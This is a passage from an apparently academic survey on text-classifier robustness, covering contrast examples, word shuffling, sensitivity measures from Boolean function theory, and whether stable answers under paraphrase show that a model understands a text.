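As a defense, they added altered questions to the training data, with "no answer" as the correct reply. The success rate of name swaps fell from 55 percent to 19 percent when they chose the alterations at random, and to 28 percent when they searched for ones that fooled the model. The overall score stayed about the same, but with random alterations, the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model predicting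 "no answer" more readily.

The same defense also weakened a shortcut. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. The model could learn to pick out the number and ignore the rest of the question. On passages with several numbers, it scored 48.0 without the defense and 58.9 when its training included altered questions. A model trained without this bias scored 80.5.

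The distinction between the two errors also applies to text classification, but the percentages do not. Changing a name in a SQuAD2.0 question usually makes the old answer wrong, whereas changing a name in a film review usually does not change the correct label. Most sentiment classifiers also have no "no answer" option, so testing them requires edits that change the correct label from one class to another.

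### Swapping words between two sentences

In natural language inference (NLI), swapping a pair of words between the premise and the hypothesis sometimes changes the label and sometimes does not. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) used such swaps to test three neural networks that predate BERT.

The first test swapped opposites between the two sentences. A sentence about a soccer game at sunset contradicts one about a basketball game at sunrise, and the two still contradict each other if "sunset" and "sunrise" change places. One model, ESIM, fell only from 97.0 to 93.3 percent accuracy, and another, DAM, stayed at 94.6 percent. Both models seemed to have learned that if one word is the opposite of another, the reverse is also true.

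Next, they swapped a general word in one sentence of a pair with a specific word in the other. If a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, it follows that two siblings are on a bridge. After the swap, she hugs him on a bridge, and it no longer follows that the siblings are on a footbridge, so the label changes from entailment to neutral. On the swapped examples whose label had changed, ESIM labeled 31.5 percent correctly, DAM 50.9 percent and the third model 27.1 percent. Guessing would give about 33 percent. On the full set before the swap, the three models had scored between 81.9 and 89.8 percent.

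The errors were strongly associated with a failure to change the prediction. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues concluded that the same insensitivity had helped the models on swapped opposites, where the label stayed the same. As further evidence, DAM was right on 567 of the 580 examples whose opposites had appeared in the same order in the training data, but on only 20 of the 40 whose opposites had not. It had apparently learned which word pairs go with contradiction, but not that the relation works in both directions.

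### Shuffling the words

A more drastic edit is to shuffle the words of a sentence, which leaves a bag-of-words classifier's answer unchanged. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) shuffled one sentence in each example that BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT had classified correctly. On five of six tasks with two labels, 75 to 90 percent of the predictions stayed the same. The sixth task was judging whether sentences were grammatical, and there the models called most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, so they could detect scrambled word order when their training required it.

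In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021), Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar sorted the words in input sentences alphabetically. RoBERTa kept its prediction on 79 percent of MultiNLI examples when the hypothesis was sorted, and on 83 percent of sorted sentences from film reviews. RoBERTa's average confidence was about 95 percent across all the ways they scrambled MultiNLI.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words of each MultiNLI example 100 times. For 98.7 percent of the examples, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version, but a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. The average is more informative. On examples that RoBERTa had classified correctly in their normal order, it also gave the correct label to an average of 71 percent of the shuffled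 versions. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would have scored 100 percent, so RoBERTa did use word order to some extent.

These results do not strictly measure undersensitivity, because a scrambled sentence has no correct label. Human readers can also guess what some scrambled sentences meant. One shuffled review in the study by Pham and colleagues still contains "film", "thrilling" and "performances", and a reader would probably take it as praise. Sinha and colleagues asked two NLI experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, and the experts gave the original label for 58 and 38 percent of them. The researchers had chosen only pairs for which RoBERTa gave the original label.

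Pham and colleagues came closer to a test of meaning by swapping two nouns, which turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The new question is grammatical but means something else. When the task was to decide whether two questions were duplicates, 87 percent of the models' correct predictions did not change after such a swap. On film reviews the figure was 98 percent, but this is less worrying because swapping two nouns seldom reverses an opinion.

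Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled text. The share of examples with at least one shuffle that the model labeled correctly fell from 98 to 33 percent. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples hardly changed (90.5 percent before, 90.8 after), so it would not have distinguished the two models.

### Small edits that change the label

A contrast example is a readable text that someone has edited slightly so that its correct label changes, which avoids the problem of meaningless text. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced an opinion word, while others kept it and changed its context, for example by turning "fantastic" into "supposed to be fantastic".

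The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two kinds of classifier on 488 original test reviews and their edited versions.

| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 1,700 originals | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Naive Bayes, 19,000 originals | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| BERT, 1,700 originals | 87.4 | 82.2 |
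| BERT, 19,000 originals | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| BERT, 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 88.5 | 95.1 |

More ordinary training data made naive Bayes better on the original reviews but worse on the edited ones. BERT lost only about five points on the edited reviews, so it must have responded to many of the changes.

BERT did much worse on NLI. After training on about 500,000 original SNLI pairs, it was right on 90.4 percent of the original test pairs, 74.3 percent of pairs with an edited hypothesis and 54.3 percent of pairs with an edited premise. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell from 69.0 to 15.4 percent on pairs with an edited premise, far below chance, because the cues in the unchanged hypotheses still pointed to the old labels.

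Training on the edited examples helped, but the models may have learned something narrower than the researchers intended. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple editing patterns may change only some of the features that matter for the label. The edits also left traces, and Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77 percent of the time.

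### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset builders write such edits for their own test sets. A contrast set is a group of examples that closely resemble one test example but usually have a different correct label from it. The researchers recommend that experts write these examples without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits do not target one model's weaknesses. For most of the ten datasets they tried, an edit took one to three minutes.

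A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every example in the set right, including the original. Its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. The table gives the results, in percent, for three of the datasets.

| Task and model | Original test set | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
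| Yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

The film review figures give a rough estimate of undersensitivity. Each set contains one original and one edited review with opposite labels, so a model that is right on exactly one has given both the same label. BERT was right on both in 77.8 percent of sets. Its accuracy on the original reviews and on the edited ones was high enough that it can rarely have been wrong on both reviews in a set, so it must have given both the same label in about 22 percent of sets. A paraphrase test would not have caught any of these errors.

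The edited reviews were about as easy for people as the originals. When the researchers tested themselves on reviews that others in the group had edited, they scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edited versions. On one reading comprehension dataset, however, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the models' losses there may reflect harder questions.

A model that fails a contrast set has misjudged how a particular change affects the label. Passing is less conclusive, because nobody can write every edit that would change a text's label, and the model may still misjudge the edits that the set leaves out.

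### When training for stability makes a model too stable

Training an oversensitive classifier to ignore small changes can make it undersensitive if some of those changes alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with pictures of handwritten digits. Common training methods teach a classifier to keep its answer under any change below a fixed size, but the researchers could turn a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

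A digit classifier might keep its answer under every change to a picture up to some size limit. If that limit is above the size of the smallest change that turns the picture into a different digit, the classifier will mislabel the new digit. If the limit is below that size, the classifier may still wrongly change its answer after larger, harmless changes. A single limit can avoid both errors only if the measure of size ranks every harmless change below every change that alters the digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

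Researchers tested a classifier of digit pictures with a mathematical guarantee that it would label 87 percent of test pictures correctly, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered pictures within this limit, some with a program and some by hand. Human labelers saw a new digit in 37 percent of the program's pictures and 88 percent of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with the labelers on 60 percent of the program's pictures and 12 percent of the handmade ones, which is about as often as the labelers still saw the original digit.

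Distance is also hard to measure in text. "The plot was not awful" differs from "The plot was awful" by one added word, while the paraphrase "Dreadful storyline" shares no words with "The plot was awful". Counting changed words would make the opposite opinion a closer match than the paraphrase.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested BERT and RoBERTa for the trade-off. They trained the models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near-synonyms so that the model learns to give the same answer. They then ran a synonym attack and an antonym attack. The synonym attack replaces words with near-synonyms and succeeds if the prediction changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The table gives their results on MultiNLI, in percent.

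| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER made both models much more stable when words were replaced with synonyms, but raised the success rate of the antonym attack by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed little.

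The antonym figures probably overstate undersensitivity, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct label. Chen and colleagues give the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which entails "we should have some outdoor activities" even if "great" is replaced with "bad". But this flaw affects all the training methods, so it does not obviously explain the increase under SAFER.

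The trade-off does not always occur. Another method, A2T, trains on synonym replacements that fool the model. It reduced the synonym attack's success rate on BERT from 36.6 to 21.7 percent, while the antonym attack's success rate stayed about the same (57.5 percent before, 56.5 after). When Chen and colleagues attacked the SAFER models by adding or removing negation, they found a trade-off on pairs of Quora questions but no significant one on MultiNLI.

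Their remedy, shown as "balanced" in the table, trains on both kinds of replacement. It adds a penalty that depends on distances between the model's internal representations of three texts:

penalty = max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)).

Here x is the original, xₛ is a version with synonyms, xₐ is a version with an antonym, d is the distance between two texts, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. After training with this penalty, both attacks succeeded less often than after ordinary training, though the synonym attack still succeeded more than twice as often as after SAFER. Since training and testing used the same kinds of word substitution, the results do not show whether the balanced models would handle an edit such as "far from awful".

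### Edits and current language models

All these error rates come from models released in 2022 or earlier, and current language models may make far fewer such mistakes. Shaib and colleagues tested newer models with antonym swaps, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did so with noun deletions. But neither edit reliably gives the text a new correct label, so those results do not measure undersensitivity as contrast examples do.

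Language models can also write or check the edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines edits by ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and NLI examples, and compares them with the parts of the text that people considered relevant to the label. An edit that changes a model's own prediction shows what the model responds to, but someone still has to check whether the correct label has changed.

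*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested whether two language models could do that checking. They judged 529 reviews that workers had edited to change the opinion about food or service. According to the majority of five other workers, 89 of the edits had failed to change the label as intended. An acceptance rule based on the models' judgments rejected 84 percent of these failures, and the share of correct edits rose from 83 percent in the full set to 94 percent among those accepted. The rule also rejected half of the edits that the human labels counted as correct, partly for clumsy wording or for other changes in meaning that those labels did not cover. If the rule tends to reject subtler edits, a contrast set filtered this way could be easier than the one the workers wrote.

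## Tasks in which a few words settle the label

Contrast examples are harder to write for some tasks than for others. An editor would have to rewrite most of a football report before it stopped being sports news, but can often turn an entailment into a contradiction by changing one word. A topic classifier can therefore be right without using most of the wording, while a classifier for natural language inference (NLI) cannot.

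The value of a low flip rate therefore depends on the task. A crude word rule can be very stable in both topic labelling and inference. It may also be mostly right in topic labelling, but it gets many answers wrong in inference.

### Counting the changes that matter

Computer scientists have a measure for this difference, which they developed for Boolean functions. These take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is

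s(f, x) = the number of bits in x that change the output when flipped on their own.

Majority returns 1 if more than half the bits are ones. Parity returns 1 if the number of ones is even. For three bits, the sensitivities are:

| Input | Majority | Single flips that change it | Parity | Single flips that change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
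| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Six of the eight possible three-bit strings have one or two ones, and each of these has sensitivity 2 under majority. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore 6 × 2/8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for parity. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that average sensitivity grows with the square root of the length for majority and with the length itself for parity. At 101 bits, it is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

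Sensitivity also limits how often random changes alter the output. If each bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to explain robustness to noise. With 101 bits and p = 1 percent, the output of majority changes at most 8 percent of the time. The output of parity changes 43.5 percent of the time, so a program that computed parity perfectly would look very unstable, even though every change in its output would be correct.

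### From bits to sentences

A word has no opposite value to flip to, and a random replacement usually produces nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore consider only replacements that are likely in texts of the same kind. They represent the label as a score between −1 and 1. For a part P of a text x, they define

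s(f, x, P) = the variance of f over likely texts that match x everywhere outside P.

If half the likely replacements reverse the label, the variance is 1, the maximum. Block sensitivity is the highest sum of variances across all ways of dividing the text into non-overlapping parts. It is roughly the number of separate parts that could each be changed to alter the label. Task sensitivity is the average block sensitivity over many texts.

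One of their examples is the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Replacing a single adjective hardly ever makes it negative, because the other adjectives make the replacement likely to be another compliment. Only replacing one longer phrase could change the label, and the block sensitivity is 0.93. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacing any one of three parts could make the review negative. For instance, "funny" could become "bleak", or "behavior" could become "movies". The block sensitivity of this review is 1.88.

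The rule that labels a review negative if it contains "awful" has low block sensitivity. If the word occurs once, only editing the part that contains it can change the label, so the block sensitivity is at most 1, however long the review is.

### Fifteen language tasks

Hahn and colleagues estimated task sensitivity by using XLNet, a language model that can fill in words at any position, to write ten replacements for each tested part of a text. For most tasks, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model then labeled the results. They used at least 150 examples for most of the 15 tasks. Because a text has too many possible parts to check them all, they mainly tried short runs of adjacent words, which can only underestimate the total sensitivity. Checking every part of 20 short reviews raised the average estimate from 1.35 to 1.59, but the two sets of estimates were almost perfectly correlated.

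| Estimated sensitivity | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Low | sentiment of film and product reviews; whether a sentence is subjective; similarity of two sentences; duplicate questions; parts of speech |
| Slightly higher | choosing between "himself" and "themselves" |
| Highest | inference (RTE); whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC); what a pronoun refers to (WSC) |

In an RTE example, the premise says that Steve Jobs resigned after a clash with "other Apple executives", and the hypothesis says that he worked for Apple. The models found five separate parts, two in the premise and three in the hypothesis, where a change could break the entailment. For example, replacing "other Apple executives" with "the other executives" was enough to break it.

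The sensitivity estimates predicted fairly well which tasks simple models could do. Hahn and colleagues measured how much each model reduced errors compared with always choosing the most common label. Across tasks, the correlation between this reduction and sensitivity was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and ignores order, and −0.82 for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words one after another in both directions. For RoBERTa, it was −0.05. The high-sensitivity tasks may also be hard for other reasons. RTE, for example, has little training data.

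A more serious concern is that the method measures RoBERTa's sensitivity, using its predictions in place of the correct labels. If RoBERTa misses changes of meaning, a hard task will look easy. When Hahn and colleagues instead used the BiLSTM, which did no better than chance on RTE, its sensitivity was about 0.5 on every RTE example. They therefore had people label the altered texts for RTE and SST-2, a set of film reviews. The human labels gave lower values for RTE than RoBERTa did, but RTE was still clearly more sensitive than SST-2. They did not repeat this check for duplicate questions, where the low estimate is harder to trust because Pham and colleagues found that models usually kept their answers on that task even after two nouns were swapped.

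### Why averaging words limits sensitivity

Hahn and colleagues also prove that simple lexical classifiers can only express functions whose block sensitivity stays below a fixed limit. One such classifier turns each word into a vector of length at most C, averages the vectors and passes the average to a function h, which gives the score. If h is not too steep, moving the average by a distance d changes the score by at most L × d, for some constant L. Rewriting a share a of the words, without changing the number of words, moves the average by at most 2 × a × C and therefore changes the score by at most 2 × a × C × L.

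- Each rewritten word's vector moves by at most 2C, so the average moves by at most 2Ca.
- The score therefore changes by at most 2LCa.
- The variance is half the average squared difference between two random rewrites, so it is at most ½(2LCa)² = 2L²C²a².

The shares of all the parts add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. This gives

block sensitivity ≤ 2L²C².

If the classifier uses groups of k adjacent words, each word can affect k groups, and the limit becomes 2L²C²k². Neither limit depends on the length of the text. With ten equal parts, each part has little effect on the average, so the squared shares add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

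The proof requires a smooth score. Majority is also a word-counting rule, but its output jumps at the halfway point, so no finite L applies. For example, in a string with 51 ones and 50 zeros, changing any 1 to a 0 changes the answer. L and C can also be large in a trained model, so the theorem does not show that a word-counting model must fail on any particular dataset.

### Which solution training finds first

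Transformers also tend towards low-sensitivity functions, although they do more than average their input words. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) sampled 10 million transformers with random weights and found none that computed parity on five bits. Among 10 million LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network used in a BiLSTM, about 1 in 30,000 did.

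They then trained both kinds of network on 40-bit strings with random labels. Both learned more sensitive functions as training went on, and the transformers ended with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. On two sets of film reviews, sensitivity also rose during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, did find lower sensitivity in transformers on language tasks. However, they measured sensitivity by adding slight noise to each word's numerical representation, while Bhattamishra and colleagues mostly substituted random words.

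Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that when inputs are long, a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function usually produces a much less sensitive one. Such weights are therefore isolated, and training is unlikely to find them, although the proof does not cover training itself. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labeled by a random function, and used them to label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when there were few training examples.

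The newer theory goes further, but its relevance to ordinary texts is uncertain. Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, almost every setting of a transformer's weights has some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A transformer with such weights can't compute parity at those lengths, but it also can't copy the first bit, which transformers learn to do reliably at moderate lengths.

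Vasudeva and colleagues directly tested which of two solutions a small attention model learns. In their artificial texts, a cue word always matched the label, and so did the majority of a group of other words, some of which pointed to each label. The model could therefore predict the label perfectly from either clue. Sensitivity in the table is the share of random one-word replacements that would change the answer.

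| Copies of the cue word | Majority among the other words | Sensitivity of the cue rule | Sensitivity of the majority rule | Rule the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.29 | cue word |
| 1 | 12 to 5 | 0.03 | 0 | majority |

Reversing the cue word in the test texts cut accuracy to zero in the version with three copies but left it high in the other. The model learned whichever rule was harder to break by changing one word, and did not prefer single words as such. Rules of this kind also do better on paraphrase tests, so a model may do well on such a test because of how it was trained, whether or not its rule is right.

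Noise can make a model more likely to learn a simpler rule. Peters and colleagues flipped random bits in the training inputs but kept the original labels. Transformers still learned some regular functions, including majority over an odd number of bits. When the target was a random function of a few bits, they typically learned a function that predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but was wrong on clean inputs.

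These experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so they do not show that a large language model must rely on keywords. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a model learns sensitive operations during pretraining, which a simple final classifier can then use. This would explain why sensitivity did not predict RoBERTa's accuracy across tasks. Writing out intermediate steps also helps. Hahn and Rofin's transformers could compute parity on about 300 bits when they output the running result after each bit, because each step then depended only on the previous result and the next bit.

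A model does not necessarily rely on keywords just because a few words dominate its output. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) found that only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) had a large influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, which suggests that position matters.

A preference for low sensitivity can also be useful because many language tasks have low sensitivity. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that standard transformers suit natural language much better than algorithmic tasks such as addition, although they did not measure sensitivity.

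### When a word rule is a fair solution

A topic classifier might label a text "sport" if it contains several words such as "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "offside". An editor can reverse every claim in a match report, so that the goalkeeper fails to save the penalty instead of saving it, and the report will still be about sport. The rule can fail when sports terms are used figuratively, as when a minister is said to score an own goal in a budget debate, but it will mostly be right. Stability under paraphrase is easy to achieve here because the task requires so little, but it does not mislead anyone about whether the labels are correct.

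In natural language inference, a rule that predicts the label from a single word is a shortcut. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a premise in which she is selling them, but follows from a premise in which she is giving them away. A classifier that responds to "not" would answer "contradiction" both times and be wrong the second time, so its stability under paraphrase would be misleading.

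A rule that predicts the label from a few words is fair if the correct label cannot easily change while those words stay the same. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the words in a fair rule have a high probability of sufficiency. A low sensitivity estimate doesn't show that a rule is fair, because annotation artifacts probably lower the estimate too. Hahn and colleagues point out that if one sentence of an NLI pair already predicts the label, likely changes to the other sentence will seldom alter it. A dataset full of shortcuts can therefore look like an easy task. Even a task with low sensitivity can have unfair word rules, such as one that predicts a film's rating from the name "Spielberg".

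Toxicity detection is a borderline case. Hahn and colleagues did not include it, but a few invented comments show the difficulty with labeling a comment toxic whenever it contains "idiot".

| Comment | Correct label | Rule's label |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | toxic | toxic |
| What an idiot you are | toxic | toxic |
| My boss called me an idiot | not toxic | toxic |
| My boss said I was an idiot | not toxic | toxic |

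For direct insults, labeling a comment toxic because it contains an insulting word is about as fair as labeling a text "sport" because it mentions a goalkeeper. For reported insults, the same rule is a shortcut, though it is just as stable. The distinction between a fair rule and a shortcut therefore applies to individual texts as well as to whole tasks. A rule based on the name of a religious group would be a shortcut for every text, because naming a group does not make a comment toxic.

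Film reviews vary in a similar way. SST-2 has low sensitivity on average, but its more sensitive reviews tend to mix positive and negative phrases, and both simple models that Hahn and colleagues tested were less accurate on those reviews. An average over a dataset can hide such differences. Suppose the "idiot" rule labels 950 of 1,000 comments correctly, the other 50 report an insult, and no paraphrase adds or removes the word. The rule then has a flip rate of zero and an accuracy of 95 percent, but it mislabels all 50 comments that report an insult.

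## Whether low inconsistency is evidence of understanding

A rule that labels every comment containing "idiot" as toxic can have a flip rate of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish an insult from a report of one. Researchers still often treat stable answers as a sign that a model has understood a text, and they have a reasonable argument for this.

To keep the question testable, this section defines "robust understanding" by a classifier's predictions. They must stay the same when the meaning relevant to the label stays the same, and change correctly when that meaning changes, even where shortcuts are absent or misleading. A paraphrase test checks only whether predictions stay the same.

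### The argument from stable answers

The argument has three premises:

1. A system that understands a text gives the same answer when someone rewords it.
2. This classifier gives the same answer when someone rewords a text.
3. Understanding is the best explanation for the classifier's stable answers.

The conclusion that the classifier probably understands the texts depends on the claim that understanding best explains its stable answers. That claim is needed because stable answers can have other causes. For example, a program that picks legal chess moves at random never makes an illegal move, like a person who understands chess, but it doesn't understand the game.

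The claim that understanding leads to stable answers is less controversial. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, argue that any study of whether a model understands meaning should at least test it on rewordings. They tested six natural language inference (NLI) models with 87 to 91 percent accuracy on MultiNLI. For each example that an NLI model classified correctly, a language model reworded the hypothesis in five ways. The researchers kept only rewordings that the same NLI model classified as both entailing the original and following from it.

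At least one of the five rewordings changed the model's answer for 11 to 17 percent of the MultiNLI examples and 31 to 57 percent of the harder ANLI examples. These models labeled two sentences as equivalent but then assigned them different relations to the same premise, which is strong evidence against robust understanding of those examples.

Stable answers are weaker evidence for understanding than unstable answers are against it. Verma and colleagues call robustness to paraphrase necessary for any system that understands language, but say it may not be sufficient, because such a system must also handle many other aspects of meaning. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may not understand even the examples on which its answers are stable.

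A system that understands a text should nearly always give the same answer when the text is paraphrased, but not necessarily every time. Paraphrases can differ in small details, and a careful reader might change a close decision because of them.

The argument that low inconsistency is evidence of understanding is strongest when the classifier is also accurate. If it is right far more often than chance, uses all the labels, and keeps its correct answers when people change both the words and the sentence structure, it cannot be giving every input the same answer or relying only on memorized sentences.

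Srikanth and colleagues also propose using consistency to find the cause of a model's errors, a more modest use that does not assume a stable model understands. If a child gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong, the cause may be the language or the arithmetic. Similarly, a model that fails on every wording of a problem probably lacks the knowledge or reasoning to solve it, whereas one that fails on only some wordings has trouble with the language.

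There are four main rival explanations for a low flip rate:

- **Constant output:** the classifier gives the same label to nearly every text.
- **A surviving shortcut:** the classifier relies on a feature that the paraphrases keep.
- **An easy task:** a few words settle the label, so even a crude rule is stable and mostly right.
- **Timid paraphrases:** the rewordings change too little to affect the answers of most classifiers.

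Several of these can be true of the same test.

### Stable models that perform no better than chance

The clearest evidence for rival accounts of low inconsistency comes from models that cannot do the task. Srikanth and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model and a BiLSTM on ParaNLU's abductive problems, which ask for the more plausible of two explanations. Both models had a paraphrastic consistency (P_C) of 100 percent, but they answered only about 52 percent of the reworded problems correctly, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

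A model that always chose the same option would have a P_C of 100, but that probably does not explain both results. If both models had done this, their accuracies on the same test set would have been equal or added up to 100, but they were 52.4 and 51.6. A model that based its choice only on the two observations in each problem would also be perfectly consistent, because the paraphrasers left those unchanged.

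The table shows the results, in percent, for the defeasible problems built from SNLI, in which a model judges whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. All figures are weighted to represent an ordinary test set. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from wording.

| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | P_C | Variance due to wording |
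|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6 | 80.9 | 38 |
| BiLSTM | 60.4 | 74.2 | 54 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3 | 88.0 | 24 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6 | 90.1 | 38 |
| DeBERTa | 80.5 | 84.1 | 51 |

GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, received the definition of the task and 36 solved examples in its prompt. It did little better than guessing, yet its P_C was almost as high as RoBERTa's. In the last column, which corrects P_C for accuracy, wording accounts for 24 percent of the variance for Curie and 38 percent for RoBERTa, which makes Curie look considerably steadier. The bag-of-words model matches RoBERTa on this measure, although RoBERTa's accuracy on the paraphrases was 32 percentage points higher. The corrected measure therefore does not measure understanding.

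After fine-tuning on 5 percent of the data, or about 1,400 to 3,800 examples, RoBERTa still gave every problem the same answer. As Srikanth and colleagues added data, the model became more accurate but less consistent. They attribute the drop in consistency to the finer distinctions the model was learning to make, and think that consistency might rise again with more data. A developer who picked the most consistent of these versions would have chosen one of the least useful.

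Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar pattern across 34 language models. They used six benchmarks of four-choice questions and had GPT-4o mini reword each question five times. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70 to 85 percent of the questions. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51).

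Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they hardly understand the question, but say this does not explain why the most consistent models were also wrong most often. Their accuracy figures suggest that these models simply chose the same option number every time. Their scores would then be the share of questions for which that option was correct. Falcon 7B, two sizes of Bloom and the smallest EuroLLM model had identical scores on all six benchmarks (22, 25, 23, 27, 22 and 25 percent). Models from three different families would be unlikely to match so exactly unless they all chose the same option.

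Newer models can also give the same answer to most examples when the texts are unfamiliar. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from NLI examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer on 87 percent of MultiNLI, up from 52 percent with the texts intact. Muse Glimmer 30B gave its most common answer to 96 to 99 percent of the examples without nouns on three datasets. Ordinary paraphrases change a text much less than deleting its nouns does, so these figures do not measure how often this happens in a paraphrase test, but they are reason enough for testers to check the distribution of answers even when a model is new.

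### Shortcuts, easy tasks and mild rewording

When a model uses all its labels and is often right, a shortcut that survives paraphrasing is a more plausible alternative to understanding than constant output is. Results from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis support the shortcut explanation. They identified the MultiNLI examples that a classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone. The three language models that were most robust to word deletions on this dataset lost less accuracy on these examples than on the rest. But when the deleted words were function words, which include many of the cues, accuracy fell more on these examples than on the rest.

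They also tested whether the models had seen the examples in training. Because the training data of the OLMo models are public, they could search similar data for the premises. They found 72 percent of the premises from the first round of ANLI and 21 percent of those from MultiNLI, yet the models handled deletions much better on MultiNLI. In 80 comparisons between examples with and without a matching premise, the average difference was less than one percentage point. These results support shortcuts over memorization as the explanation, at least for deletions.

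A shortcut that survives paraphrasing could also explain some of the stability in the experiment by Lunardi and colleagues. They reworded the questions but not the answer options, so a model that chose the most plausible-looking option without using the question would never change its answer.

A model can give stable answers because a task is easy, even if it isn't using a faulty rule. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* argues that stability depends heavily on how hard a task is for a model and is not mainly a fixed trait of the model.

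In this 2026 paper, performance on a benchmark correlates strongly with stability under rewording, beyond what high accuracy guarantees by itself. If this correlation holds, good performance is a reason to expect stable answers, but not the reverse, because stable answers may only mean that the task was easy for the model.

High accuracy guarantees some stability. A model that is right on 95 percent of the original questions and 95 percent of the rewordings can change its answer on at most 10 percent of the questions. This probably accounts for part of the positive correlation that Lunardi and colleagues found among larger models.

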